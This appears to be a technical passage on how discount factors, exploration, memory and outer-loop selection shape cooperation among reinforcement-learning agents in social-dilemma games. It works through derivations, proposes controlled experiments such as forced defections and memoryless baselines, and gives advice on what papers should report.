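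The effect may instead come from how hard each behaviour is to learn. Leibo and colleagues argue that hunting alone is easier to learn because a lone wolf can ignore its partner's position. Larger networks and a larger store of past experience both reduced lone captures. A higher γ makes returns noisier and often slows learning, so it could leave more wolves with the easier policy. In Gathering, defection is harder to learn because the agent has to aim at a moving rival. Slower learning would therefore reduce defection there, and the stronger incentive to tag must have outweighed that reduction.

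Another possible explanation is that wolves with a low γ hunt badly. A reward 50 steps away is weighted by 0.61 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.005 at γ = 0.9. If wolves with a low γ take longer to close in, their partners have more time to arrive by chance, and the number of wolves per capture rises even if none of them try to cooperate. Leibo and colleagues do not test either explanation. Comparing the time per capture at each γ would be a simple way to test the second.

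### When the environment punishes overuse

In many games about shared resources, restraint is rewarded later, because overuse damages the resource and the agents earn less from it afterwards. Geng and colleagues study this in a donation game with two states. A cooperator always gives up c, and its partner gains b_A in a productive state A or a smaller b_B in a degraded state B. The next state is A if both agents cooperate and B if either defects. The agents observe the current state but not each other's past actions.

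Suppose both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects once saves c. In the next round its partner still cooperates, but the benefit is b_B instead of b_A. Both cooperate in that round, so the state then returns to A. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when

γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or γ > c/(b_A − b_B)

Agents can also cooperate in A and defect in B. One defection then leads to permanent mutual defection, and this harsher penalty lowers the threshold to c/b_A. The table uses Geng and colleagues' values of b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1. The last column applies their formulas for agents that choose at random 1% of the time.

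| Agents cooperate in | Stable when exploration is very rare | With 5, 2 and 1 | With 1% exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | Always | Any γ | Any γ |
| A only | γ > c/b_A | γ above 0.20 | γ from 0.202 to 0.985 |
| Both states | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) | γ above 0.33 | γ above 0.337 |

In 100 simulated runs at γ = 0.999, agents that began by defecting learned to cooperate in both states. At that γ, cooperating only in state A is unstable even with 1% exploration. The agents used tables of values, not neural networks.

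Cooperating in both states requires no reciprocity, because neither agent makes its action depend on what the other did. Against such a partner in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, the discounted future cancels. Here the learner's action changes the next state, so part of the future remains in the comparison:

Q(C) − Q(D) = γ(b_A − b_B) − c

The partner still has to cooperate. If it always defects, the state is B whatever the learner does and cooperating only loses c, so permanent defection stays stable. The policy of cooperating only in A is closer to reciprocity, since the state is B only if someone defected in the last round. Geng and colleagues point out that this policy corresponds to grim trigger, with the environment in effect serving as the agents' memory.

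Even a patient learner does better by defecting if the later damage is too small. If b_B were 4.5, a defection would reduce the next benefit by only 0.5, which could not outweigh a saving of 1 at any γ.

The learner must also be able to observe the damage. If both states look the same to a one-step learner without memory, it bootstraps from the same value estimate whether it cooperated or defected. That estimate again cancels when the two actions are compared, so defection looks better by c even though it reduces later rewards. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* examines how well individuals learn to cooperate with and without knowledge of the state, whereas earlier models assumed they had that knowledge. In a game with a pixel display, it is worth checking that the agent's field of view shows how depleted the resource is.

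### The risk of collapse

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar mechanism with climate change in mind. In its model, defection makes an environmental collapse more likely but not certain. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with two agents. In the prosperous state, the agents play a public goods game, in which each can contribute to a shared benefit or leave this to the other. Each defector adds 0.1 to the probability of collapse in that step. After a collapse, both agents receive −5 per step until the environment recovers. The probability of recovery is 0.01 per step, so a collapse lasts 100 steps on average.

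The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show how this can make cooperation pay. Suppose they apply in the prosperous state, and each agent receives −5 in every step of a collapse whatever it does. If both agents cooperate when they can, being in the prosperous state is worth 8/(1−0.99γ) more than being in the collapsed one. Defecting once gains 2 and adds 0.1 to the chance of losing that difference from the next step on. Cooperation is at least as good when

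0.1γ × 8/(1−0.99γ) ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 0.72

Now suppose the partner always defects. Cooperating loses the learner 1 in the current step, since it receives 0 instead of 1, but it still lowers the chance of collapse by 0.1. With both agents defecting, the prosperous state is worth 6/(1−0.79γ) more than the collapsed one, and the condition becomes

0.1γ × 6/(1−0.79γ) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 0.72

The two thresholds happen to coincide for these payoffs. Above 0.72, the learner does better by cooperating whether its partner always cooperates or always defects, so neither agent has to reward or punish the other. Here the learner's restraint lowers the risk even when its partner shows none, whereas in the two-state donation game it could not protect the environment alone.

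With other payoffs the two thresholds differ, and between them both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be stable. Barfuss and colleagues found such a range using equations that describe the average course of learning, which they ran from 250 random starting policies at each γ. The agents always ended up defecting when γ was below 0.7 and cooperating when it was above 0.85. Between those values, the outcome depended on their starting policies.

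Whether the agents cooperated also depended on earlier values of γ. As γ rose slowly during learning, they switched to cooperation at about 0.83. As it fell again, they kept cooperating until it reached 0.7. Learning was slowest at a γ of around 0.75, where it took about ten times as long as at high values. A short training run in this range, where γ matters most, could therefore stop before the agents had settled.

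The length and severity of the collapse matter as much as patience. If the environment always recovered after one step, a learner that defected in the example would lose at most 0.8 on average, less than the gain of 2 at any γ. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), a summary of the 2020 research, concludes that caring about the future is essential but the severity of the threat ultimately decides whether the actors cooperate.

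### More agents, weaker incentives

According to the same summary, a larger group needs the threat of a more severe collapse to sustain cooperation. Each actor has less influence over the outcome, while its gain from defecting can stay the same. In the example, ten agents might share the environment, with each defector adding only 0.02 to the probability of collapse. If defecting still gains 2, the threshold rises from 0.72 to about 0.93. With 100 agents, each adding 0.002 by defecting, no γ below 1 is high enough.

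Geng and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for a public goods game with k players. Contributions grow by a factor r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded one, and the players share the result equally. The chance of degradation equals the fraction of players who defect, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. When γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1, cooperating in both states is stable if

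k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

With their values of 2.8 and 1.2, groups of four need γ above 0.75 to sustain cooperation, and groups of five cannot do so at any γ. In their simulations at γ = 0.999, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as the groups grew.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes two widely used deep learning environments, Harvest and Cleanup, that pose the same difficulty. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and a patch that agents harvest too quickly does not recover. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent cannot harvest while it cleans. Restraint and cleaning both produce apples only later, and any agent can harvest them.

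Suppose that eating one more apple in Harvest reduces regrowth by 0.02 apples per step from then on, and that n agents share the patch equally. Leaving the apple pays if

(0.02/n) × γ/(1−γ) ≥ 1, or γ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.02/n)

For restraint to be the better choice, an agent alone on the patch needs a γ of at least 0.980, or an effective horizon of about 50 steps. With five agents on the patch, it needs at least 0.996, or about 250 steps. A γ of 0.99 would therefore favour restraint for a lone agent but overuse when there are five.

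*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) uses two discount factors in these environments. Each agent has one value network for acting in the game, with γ = 0.95 (an effective horizon of 20 steps), and another for deciding when to give incentives to other agents, with γ = 0.995 (200 steps). By the example's arithmetic, a 20-step horizon is too short to make restraint worthwhile even for an agent alone on a patch, so cooperation would have to rely on the incentives. The experiments kept both values fixed, so they do not show how much the longer horizon contributed.

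*Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) predicts that agents' dependence on their environment can by itself make cooperation self-sustaining. A deep learning test of that prediction would have to vary γ while keeping the resource and number of agents the same.

### A procedure for a new game

An experimenter can find out whether cooperation or defection brings later rewards before training any agents on the full problem. Researchers often use a Schelling diagram to show that a game is a social dilemma. The diagram plots the payoffs of cooperators and defectors against the number of cooperators, but it gives each agent a single payoff and so does not show when the rewards arrived. The following steps preserve the timing.

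1. **Obtain a cooperative and a defecting policy.** In a simple game, a short script for each is enough. Leibo and colleagues trained theirs by changing the environment. Agents became peaceful where apples were plentiful or removals short, and aggressive where apples were scarce and removals long. If cooperation comes in degrees, it helps to have intermediate policies as well, like those that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, generate before play begins. It is best to confirm how cooperative each policy is from its behaviour, such as how often it fires, since its reward also depends on its partner.

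2. **Play matched episodes.** Start two episodes from the same state with the same random seed and the same partner policy. The learner cooperates in one and defects in the other. At each step t after they diverge, record the difference dₜ, which is the reward from defecting minus the reward from cooperating. Continue until the differences fade or their discounted weight is negligible.

3. **Discount the differences at several values of γ.** For each pair of episodes, compute

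   D(γ) = d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + γ³d₃ + …

   and average the results over many pairs. Defection pays where the average is positive. The spread between pairs shows whether the sign is reliable.

4. **Change the partner.** Repeat the comparison with partners that always cooperate, always defect and retaliate. If delayed losses appear only with the retaliating partner, cooperation depends on reciprocity. If they also appear with a partner that ignores the past, they come from the environment.

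Having the learner defect once and then play normally isolates the consequences of that defection. Having it defect throughout the episode mixes new gains with delayed losses from earlier defections, but this may be the only option if defecting takes many coordinated steps. The result also depends on how the policies were trained. An agent trained at a low γ may tag its rival without having learned to exploit the rival's absence, which would make defection look less profitable than it can be.

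The differences also limit how often the better choice can change as γ rises. D(γ) is a polynomial in γ with these differences as coefficients, so by Descartes' rule of signs it has at most as many positive roots as the coefficients have sign changes. In the tagging example without retaliation, the differences are negative at first and then positive, so there is one threshold. Retaliation adds a later run of negative differences, which makes two thresholds possible. If both exist, tagging gives the higher discounted return only between them. Noise causes many small sign changes in averaged data, so it is better to sum the differences over blocks of steps before counting.

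In Wolfpack, the matched episodes would compare a wolf that captures the prey at once with one that waits for its partner. If capturing at once brings more reward at first and less later, a higher γ favours waiting, and the rise in lone captures that Leibo and colleagues observed probably comes from how the agents learned. If it brings less reward at first and more later, hunting alone has a delayed benefit that the simple waiting calculation leaves out.

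## Testing whether the horizon caused the result

Matched episodes show how γ should change the incentives in a game, but not why a particular pair of trained agents cooperated or defected. A pair trained at γ = 0.9 may cooperate because each agent would lose by provoking the other, or because neither has explored enough to learn that defecting would increase its return. Changing only the horizon should have different effects under these two explanations, so a modest number of extra runs can often distinguish them.

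### A grid of twelve conditions

The grid crosses four discount factors with three kinds of episode, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Episodes last one round, exactly ten rounds, or a random number of rounds that averages ten, with a continuation probability p of 0.9. Every episode ends in a termination, so the target for the final round is the reward alone. All agents observe the previous joint action and the round number, even where the round number is not useful, so that their inputs are the same in every condition.

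In the random games, a reward one round ahead has a weight of pγ. The table gives this weight and the outcomes that two agents with accurate value estimates can sustain.

| γ | One round | Exactly ten rounds | Random end, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defection | Defection | Weight 0: defection |
| 0.4 | Defection | Defection | Weight 0.36: no steady mutual cooperation |
| 0.6 | Defection | Defection | Weight 0.54: cooperation under grim trigger, but not tit-for-tat |
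| 0.9 | Defection | Defection | Weight 0.81: cooperation under grim trigger or tit-for-tat |

Steady cooperation can be an equilibrium in only two of the twelve cells, and defection is also an equilibrium in both. Defection in those two cells is therefore consistent with the theory, but steady cooperation in any of the other ten needs another explanation.

At γ = 0.4, the agents could still take turns defecting in the random games. Each agent would then get a payoff of 0 whenever it was its turn to cooperate. It accepts this if refusing would lead to permanent defection and the weight on the next round is at least (P−S)/(T−P), or 1/4. A cooperation rate of 50% in this cell is therefore compatible with the theory, but a rate near 100% is not.

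Half of the cells can also reveal errors in the code. A one-round episode has no next-state value for γ to multiply, so runs that share a random seed and starting estimates should be identical at all four discount factors. If they differ, the program is probably bootstrapping from the next episode. At γ = 0 the target is the immediate reward in every round, so the end of the episode can affect only which situations the agents encounter.

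A further comparison separates the effect of γ from that of episode length. The pairs (p = 0.9, γ = 0.6) and (p = 0.6, γ = 0.9) both give a weight of 0.54, so the incentives are the same. But episodes last 10 rounds on average with the first pair and 2.5 with the second. If cooperation differs, the cause is how the agents learn from episodes of different lengths.

### What to hold fixed, and how to score the runs

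Agents should train for the same number of rounds in every cell. If they trained for the same number of episodes instead, the one-round agents would get a tenth of the experience. The exploration schedule should also be based on rounds. Starting estimates should be equally optimistic relative to the value of permanent cooperation, which is 3 in the one-round games and 15.8 in the random games at γ = 0.9.

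Batch size can also affect cooperation, and it changes with episode length if each update uses one episode. Geng and colleagues trained Q-learners in a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria even in a single round. Agents that started by defecting switched to cooperation sooner with smaller batches, because smaller samples made their updates noisier.

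The score should be undiscounted reward per round, because discounted return rises with γ even when behaviour stays the same. Reward per round also distinguishes patterns that have the same cooperation rate, such as the three below, which all have a rate of 50%.

| Pattern | Reward per agent per round |
|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation and mutual defection alternate | 2.00 |
| Both agents choose at random | 2.25 |
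| The agents take turns cheating each other | 2.50 |

In the random games, it is best to divide total reward by total rounds, because averaging each episode's score gives too much weight to short episodes. If agents cooperate only in the first round, they cooperate in 10% of all rounds, but averaging the rates for each episode gives about 26%.

Before pairing two learners, it helps to run the grid against a scripted grim-trigger partner whose play doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. Each cell then has one best strategy. The learner should defect throughout at γ = 0 and 0.4. At 0.6 and 0.9 it should defect in the one-round games, cooperate for nine rounds of the ten-round games and then defect, and cooperate throughout the random games. The incentive at γ = 0.6 is small, since cooperating in the random games is worth 6.52 and defecting 6.17. A learner that fails this test has an estimation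 problem, and its defection against another learner is little evidence of the horizon's effect.

### Controls that remove the threat of retaliation

Retaliation can deter an agent only if the agent values later rewards and its partner can respond to what it did. An experimenter can remove the first condition by setting γ to 0 and the second by removing both agents' memory. Replacing the previous joint action with a constant and resetting any recurrent state after every round removes memory without changing the size of the network.

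The memoryless control is especially useful at high γ, because memoryless agents are still subject to the side effects of a high γ on learning. Suppose that when γ rises from 0.4 to 0.9, cooperation in the random games rises from 5% to 60% for agents with memory and from 5% to 25% for memoryless agents. Then 20 of the 55 percentage points occur without any possibility of retaliation, and only the remaining 35 are evidence for retaliation.

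Agents do not always defect under these controls. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied memoryless Q-learners in a game where each agent can invest two dollars in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. An agent always earns more by keeping its money. With γ = 0.9, an exploration rate ε of 0.1 and optimistic starting estimates, the agents learned to defect only when g was low. At higher values they cooperated most of the time, with occasional spells of defection.

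As in Geng and colleagues' one-shot donation game, this cooperation comes from outdated estimates. While the agents are defecting, they rarely update their estimate for cooperation, so it still reflects the earlier period when both cooperated.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They proved that it does not occur in algorithms that update the estimates for all actions at the same speed. This suggests a simple check in a matrix game, where the experimenter can compute what the other action would have earned and update both estimates every round. Doing so should eliminate cooperation that depends on outdated estimates but not cooperation supported by retaliation.

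### How little exploration is too little

Geng and colleagues' limit on exploration in the donation game, ε < 1 − √(c/b), is the same as Banchio and Mantegazza's, ε < 1 − √((2−g)/g), because investing in the shared pool costs an agent 2−g and gives its partner g. Below this limit, the system has a resting point where the estimates for cooperation and defection are equal and the agents switch back and forth between the two. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) uses simulations to extend the analysis to agents that explore at different rates.

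Geng and colleagues also give the share of time for which the agents prefer cooperation at this point:

1/2 + [1/(2(1−ε))] √( [b(1−ε)² − c] / (b−c) )

The standard game is not a donation game, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. Repeating the derivation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 gives a limit on ε of about 0.35. The table shows the share of time in both games.

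| Exploration rate ε | Donation game, b = 2 and c = 1 | Standard game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 85% |
| 0.3 | None: agents settle on defection | 69% |
| 0.4 | None: agents settle on defection | None: agents settle on defection |

Neither the condition nor the share depends on the discount factor γ. Memoryless learners with ε = 0.1 and optimistic starting estimates could therefore cooperate about 94% of the time at both γ = 0 and γ = 0.9. An experimenter who ran only γ = 0.9 might wrongly attribute the cooperation to the long horizon, and running γ = 0 as well would reveal the mistake. The formulas assume a small learning rate and identical starting estimates. If the starting estimates differ, the dynamics can be chaotic, although Banchio and Mantegazza report that these dynamics stay near a similar point.

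Cooperation can also persist after exploration stops. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, found that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether memoryless learners end up cooperating or defecting as their exploration gradually disappears. In Dolgopolov's 2021 working paper, each estimate moves only toward the immediate reward, so these learners in effect have γ = 0.

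Suppose that in the standard game both agents estimate cooperation at 3 and defection at 1, the payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each exploratory defection against a cooperating partner earns 5. An agent needs seven of these before its estimate for defection exceeds 3 if its learning rate is 0.1, but only one if the rate is 0.6. At the lower rate, if exploration stops before the seventh, the agents keep cooperating although neither has any reason to.

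Raising ε is therefore a natural check, but the result can be ambiguous because exploration also weakens cooperation that retaliation supports. Keeping ε constant and repeating the γ = 0 control at each value of ε avoids this problem. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied memory-one learners that never stop exploring or updating. Such learners keep moving between strategies, so the researchers measured the share of time spent in each pair of strategies instead of where learning ended.

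Meylahn and Schäfer found that cooperative strategies could still predominate. They predicted when this would happen by comparing how strongly agents prefer the prescribed actions under win-stay lose-shift and under permanent defection, since noise reverses a weak preference more easily than a strong one. Their predictions matched their simulations with F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.85 and 0.95. Learners with memory can therefore come to cooperate even when exploration does not decline.

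### When an outer loop looks further ahead

Setting γ to 0 makes the learning rule short-sighted, but another part of the training process may still select for long-term reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested for this by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
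|---|---|---|
| Agent defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Agent cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and 1 less in the next. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect, and agents that used REINFORCE with γ = 0 almost always did.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The learners then often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacements. Each learner still had γ = 0, but those that had cooperated earlier were earning more when the method compared them, so it copied their policies.

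Krueger and colleagues also replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the reward summed over several steps. Cooperation appeared only when the sum covered more than one step, as expected if the longer timescale was the cause. But population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step. The researchers suggest that it also favoured cooperators because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, and so receives more reward.

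Ordinary Q-learning can pick up the same correlation without an outer loop. With γ = 0 and ε = 0.1, agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that mostly defects usually faces its own previous defection, so its estimate for defecting falls toward −0.45. As in the earlier problem of outdated estimates, its estimate for cooperating may still be close to −0.05 from a period when it mostly cooperated.

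To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. Cooperation fell nearly to the baseline in most settings, but still reached 20% in small populations with very short intervals. The method did not work well in their larger simulation of news recommendation. In a social dilemma, the equivalent control is to change partners after every round and withhold each partner's history.

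Choosing which runs to report can also act as an outer loop. If one pair in ten cooperates by chance, an experimenter who trains ten pairs and keeps the one with the highest reward will have a cooperative pair about 65% of the time. Choosing settings in advance and reporting every run is safer.

### Forcing one defection

If retaliation sustains cooperation, a defection should provoke a response that makes it unprofitable. An experimenter can test this directly after training:

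1. Freeze both policies, turn off exploration and let the agents play until they have settled into their usual pattern.
2. Copy the game at that point. In one copy, let play continue. In the other, make one agent defect for a single round and then return control to its policy.
3. Compare the partner's actions in the two copies. The partner has retaliated only if it defects where it would otherwise have cooperated.
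4. Subtract the defector's rewards in the undisturbed copy from its rewards in the other, and discount the differences.

The table gives the results for pairs that use the same strategy in the random games at γ = 0.9, where the weight on the next round is 0.81. For the alternating pair, the forced defection replaces a round of mutual cooperation.

| Strategy of both agents | Defector's rewards from that round on | Change in discounted return |
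|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | −6.53 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | −1.25 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5, 1, 3, 3, … | +0.38 |
| Always cooperate | 5, 3, 3, 3, … | +2.00 |
| Alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection | 5, 1, 3, 1, … | +2.00 |

Win-stay lose-shift shows why observing punishment is not enough. The partner does retaliate, but the defection still pays.

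Tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if the weight on the next round, pγ, is above 2/3. With p = 0.9, this requires γ above 0.74. If the horizon caused the cooperation, pairs that learned tit-for-tat should be unable to keep cooperating when retrained at γ = 0.6. Retraining them is a stricter test than checking whether cooperation generally rises with γ.

A test that forces a single defection can miss a more profitable way to cheat. Garrido-Merchán recommends measuring how much each agent could gain by switching to its best reply while the other's policy stays fixed. An experimenter can compute this gain exactly in a small game, or estimate it in a larger one by training a new agent against the frozen partner. Against win-stay lose-shift, permanent defection gains about 1.1 in the random games at γ = 0.9, nearly three times as much as a single defection.

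The same test should include agents trained at γ = 0. Kasberger and colleagues report that pricing algorithms in earlier studies cut their prices after a deviation and then gradually raised them again, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But Meylahn and Schäfer cite Abada and Lambin, who argue that such patterns may be artefacts of learning with declining exploration. If agents with γ = 0 respond the same way, this response is not evidence that the threat of punishment taught the agents to cooperate.

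Forcing defections at several points and in many runs also helps. A neural network may have rarely encountered defection late in training, so its response may be little more than extrapolation. In fixed-length games, an early defection leaves the partner time to respond.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| γ changes results in one-round games | The program bootstraps across the reset | Print the last target, which should equal the reward |
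| Agents cooperate at γ = 0 | Outdated estimates, or selection on later reward | Update both actions every round, and remove the outer loop |
| Agents without memory cooperate | Outdated estimates, or a trace of past actions in the observation | Raise ε, and search the observation for clues |
| Cooperation continues in the last of ten rounds | Agents have not learned that a last-round defection pays | Train a new agent against the frozen partner |
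| Agents defect at high γ | Pessimistic starting estimates, or a partner that never learned to retaliate | Raise the starting estimates, and train against scripted grim trigger |
| Cooperation is close to 50% | Alternation, turn-taking, or a mixture of different runs | Look at reward per round in each run |
| A forced defection goes unpunished | Unconditional or alternating cooperation | Measure the gain from the best reply |
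| Agents cooperate only with their training partner | A convention particular to that run | Pair agents from different runs |

Pessimistic starting estimates are worth checking for when agents defect at high γ, since Bertrand and colleagues' proof that Q-learners can leave permanent defection relied on optimistic ones. The last check in the table, Garrido-Merchán's cross-play measure, can detect, for example, that two agents cooperate only because they have learned to alternate in step.

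### What a paper should report

A paper should state the payoffs T, R, P and S, the discount factor per step, the distribution of episode lengths, and the learning target at the end of an episode, because readers need these to compute the incentive to cooperate. Readers also need the delay before retaliation, which the paper should measure in decisions if agents repeat actions or retaliate many steps later. The paper should also say what each agent remembers, whether memory survives a reset, and whether agents can observe the time.

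Readers also need to know the learning rate, the exploration schedule, the starting estimates, the batch size, and any selection among runs or settings, because each of these can produce cooperation without an incentive. Kasberger and colleagues' design is a useful model because it varies settings together. Varying one at a time would not have shown that the effect of γ depends on exploration.

A paper should report reward per round for every run, because an average can hide large differences between pairs. To support a claim that agents cooperate because of future rewards, it should also report the γ = 0 and memoryless controls, and what happens after a forced defection.

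### Does a cooperation rate measure the algorithm?

Garrido-Merchán argues that memory, the discount factor and the availability of a shared random seed influence cooperation rates at least as much as the learning algorithm does. On this view, a comparison of two algorithms is not controlled unless it states all three. This is sound practical advice, since an algorithm with a recurrent network may outperform one with a feedforward network only because its agents can remember a betrayal.

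The folk theorem does not support the ranking, however, because it does not determine which equilibrium a learner reaches. Learners can also settle on outcomes that are not equilibria, as the memoryless agents studied by Banchio and Mantegazza and by Dolgopolov did. The shared seed matters least here, because two agents can cooperate in every round without a random signal.

Kasberger and colleagues' results with R = 40 allow a rough comparison of the effects of the discount factor and exploration. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the cooperation rate by about 40 percentage points, averaged over the main runs and the runs with fifty times more exploration. The extra exploration lowered the rate by 19 points at γ = 0.9 and raised it by 30 at γ = 0.95, an average increase of only about 5. These averages seem to favour Garrido-Merchán, but the discount factor and the learning procedure determined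 the outcome jointly, so an experimenter could not measure a fixed contribution from either one.
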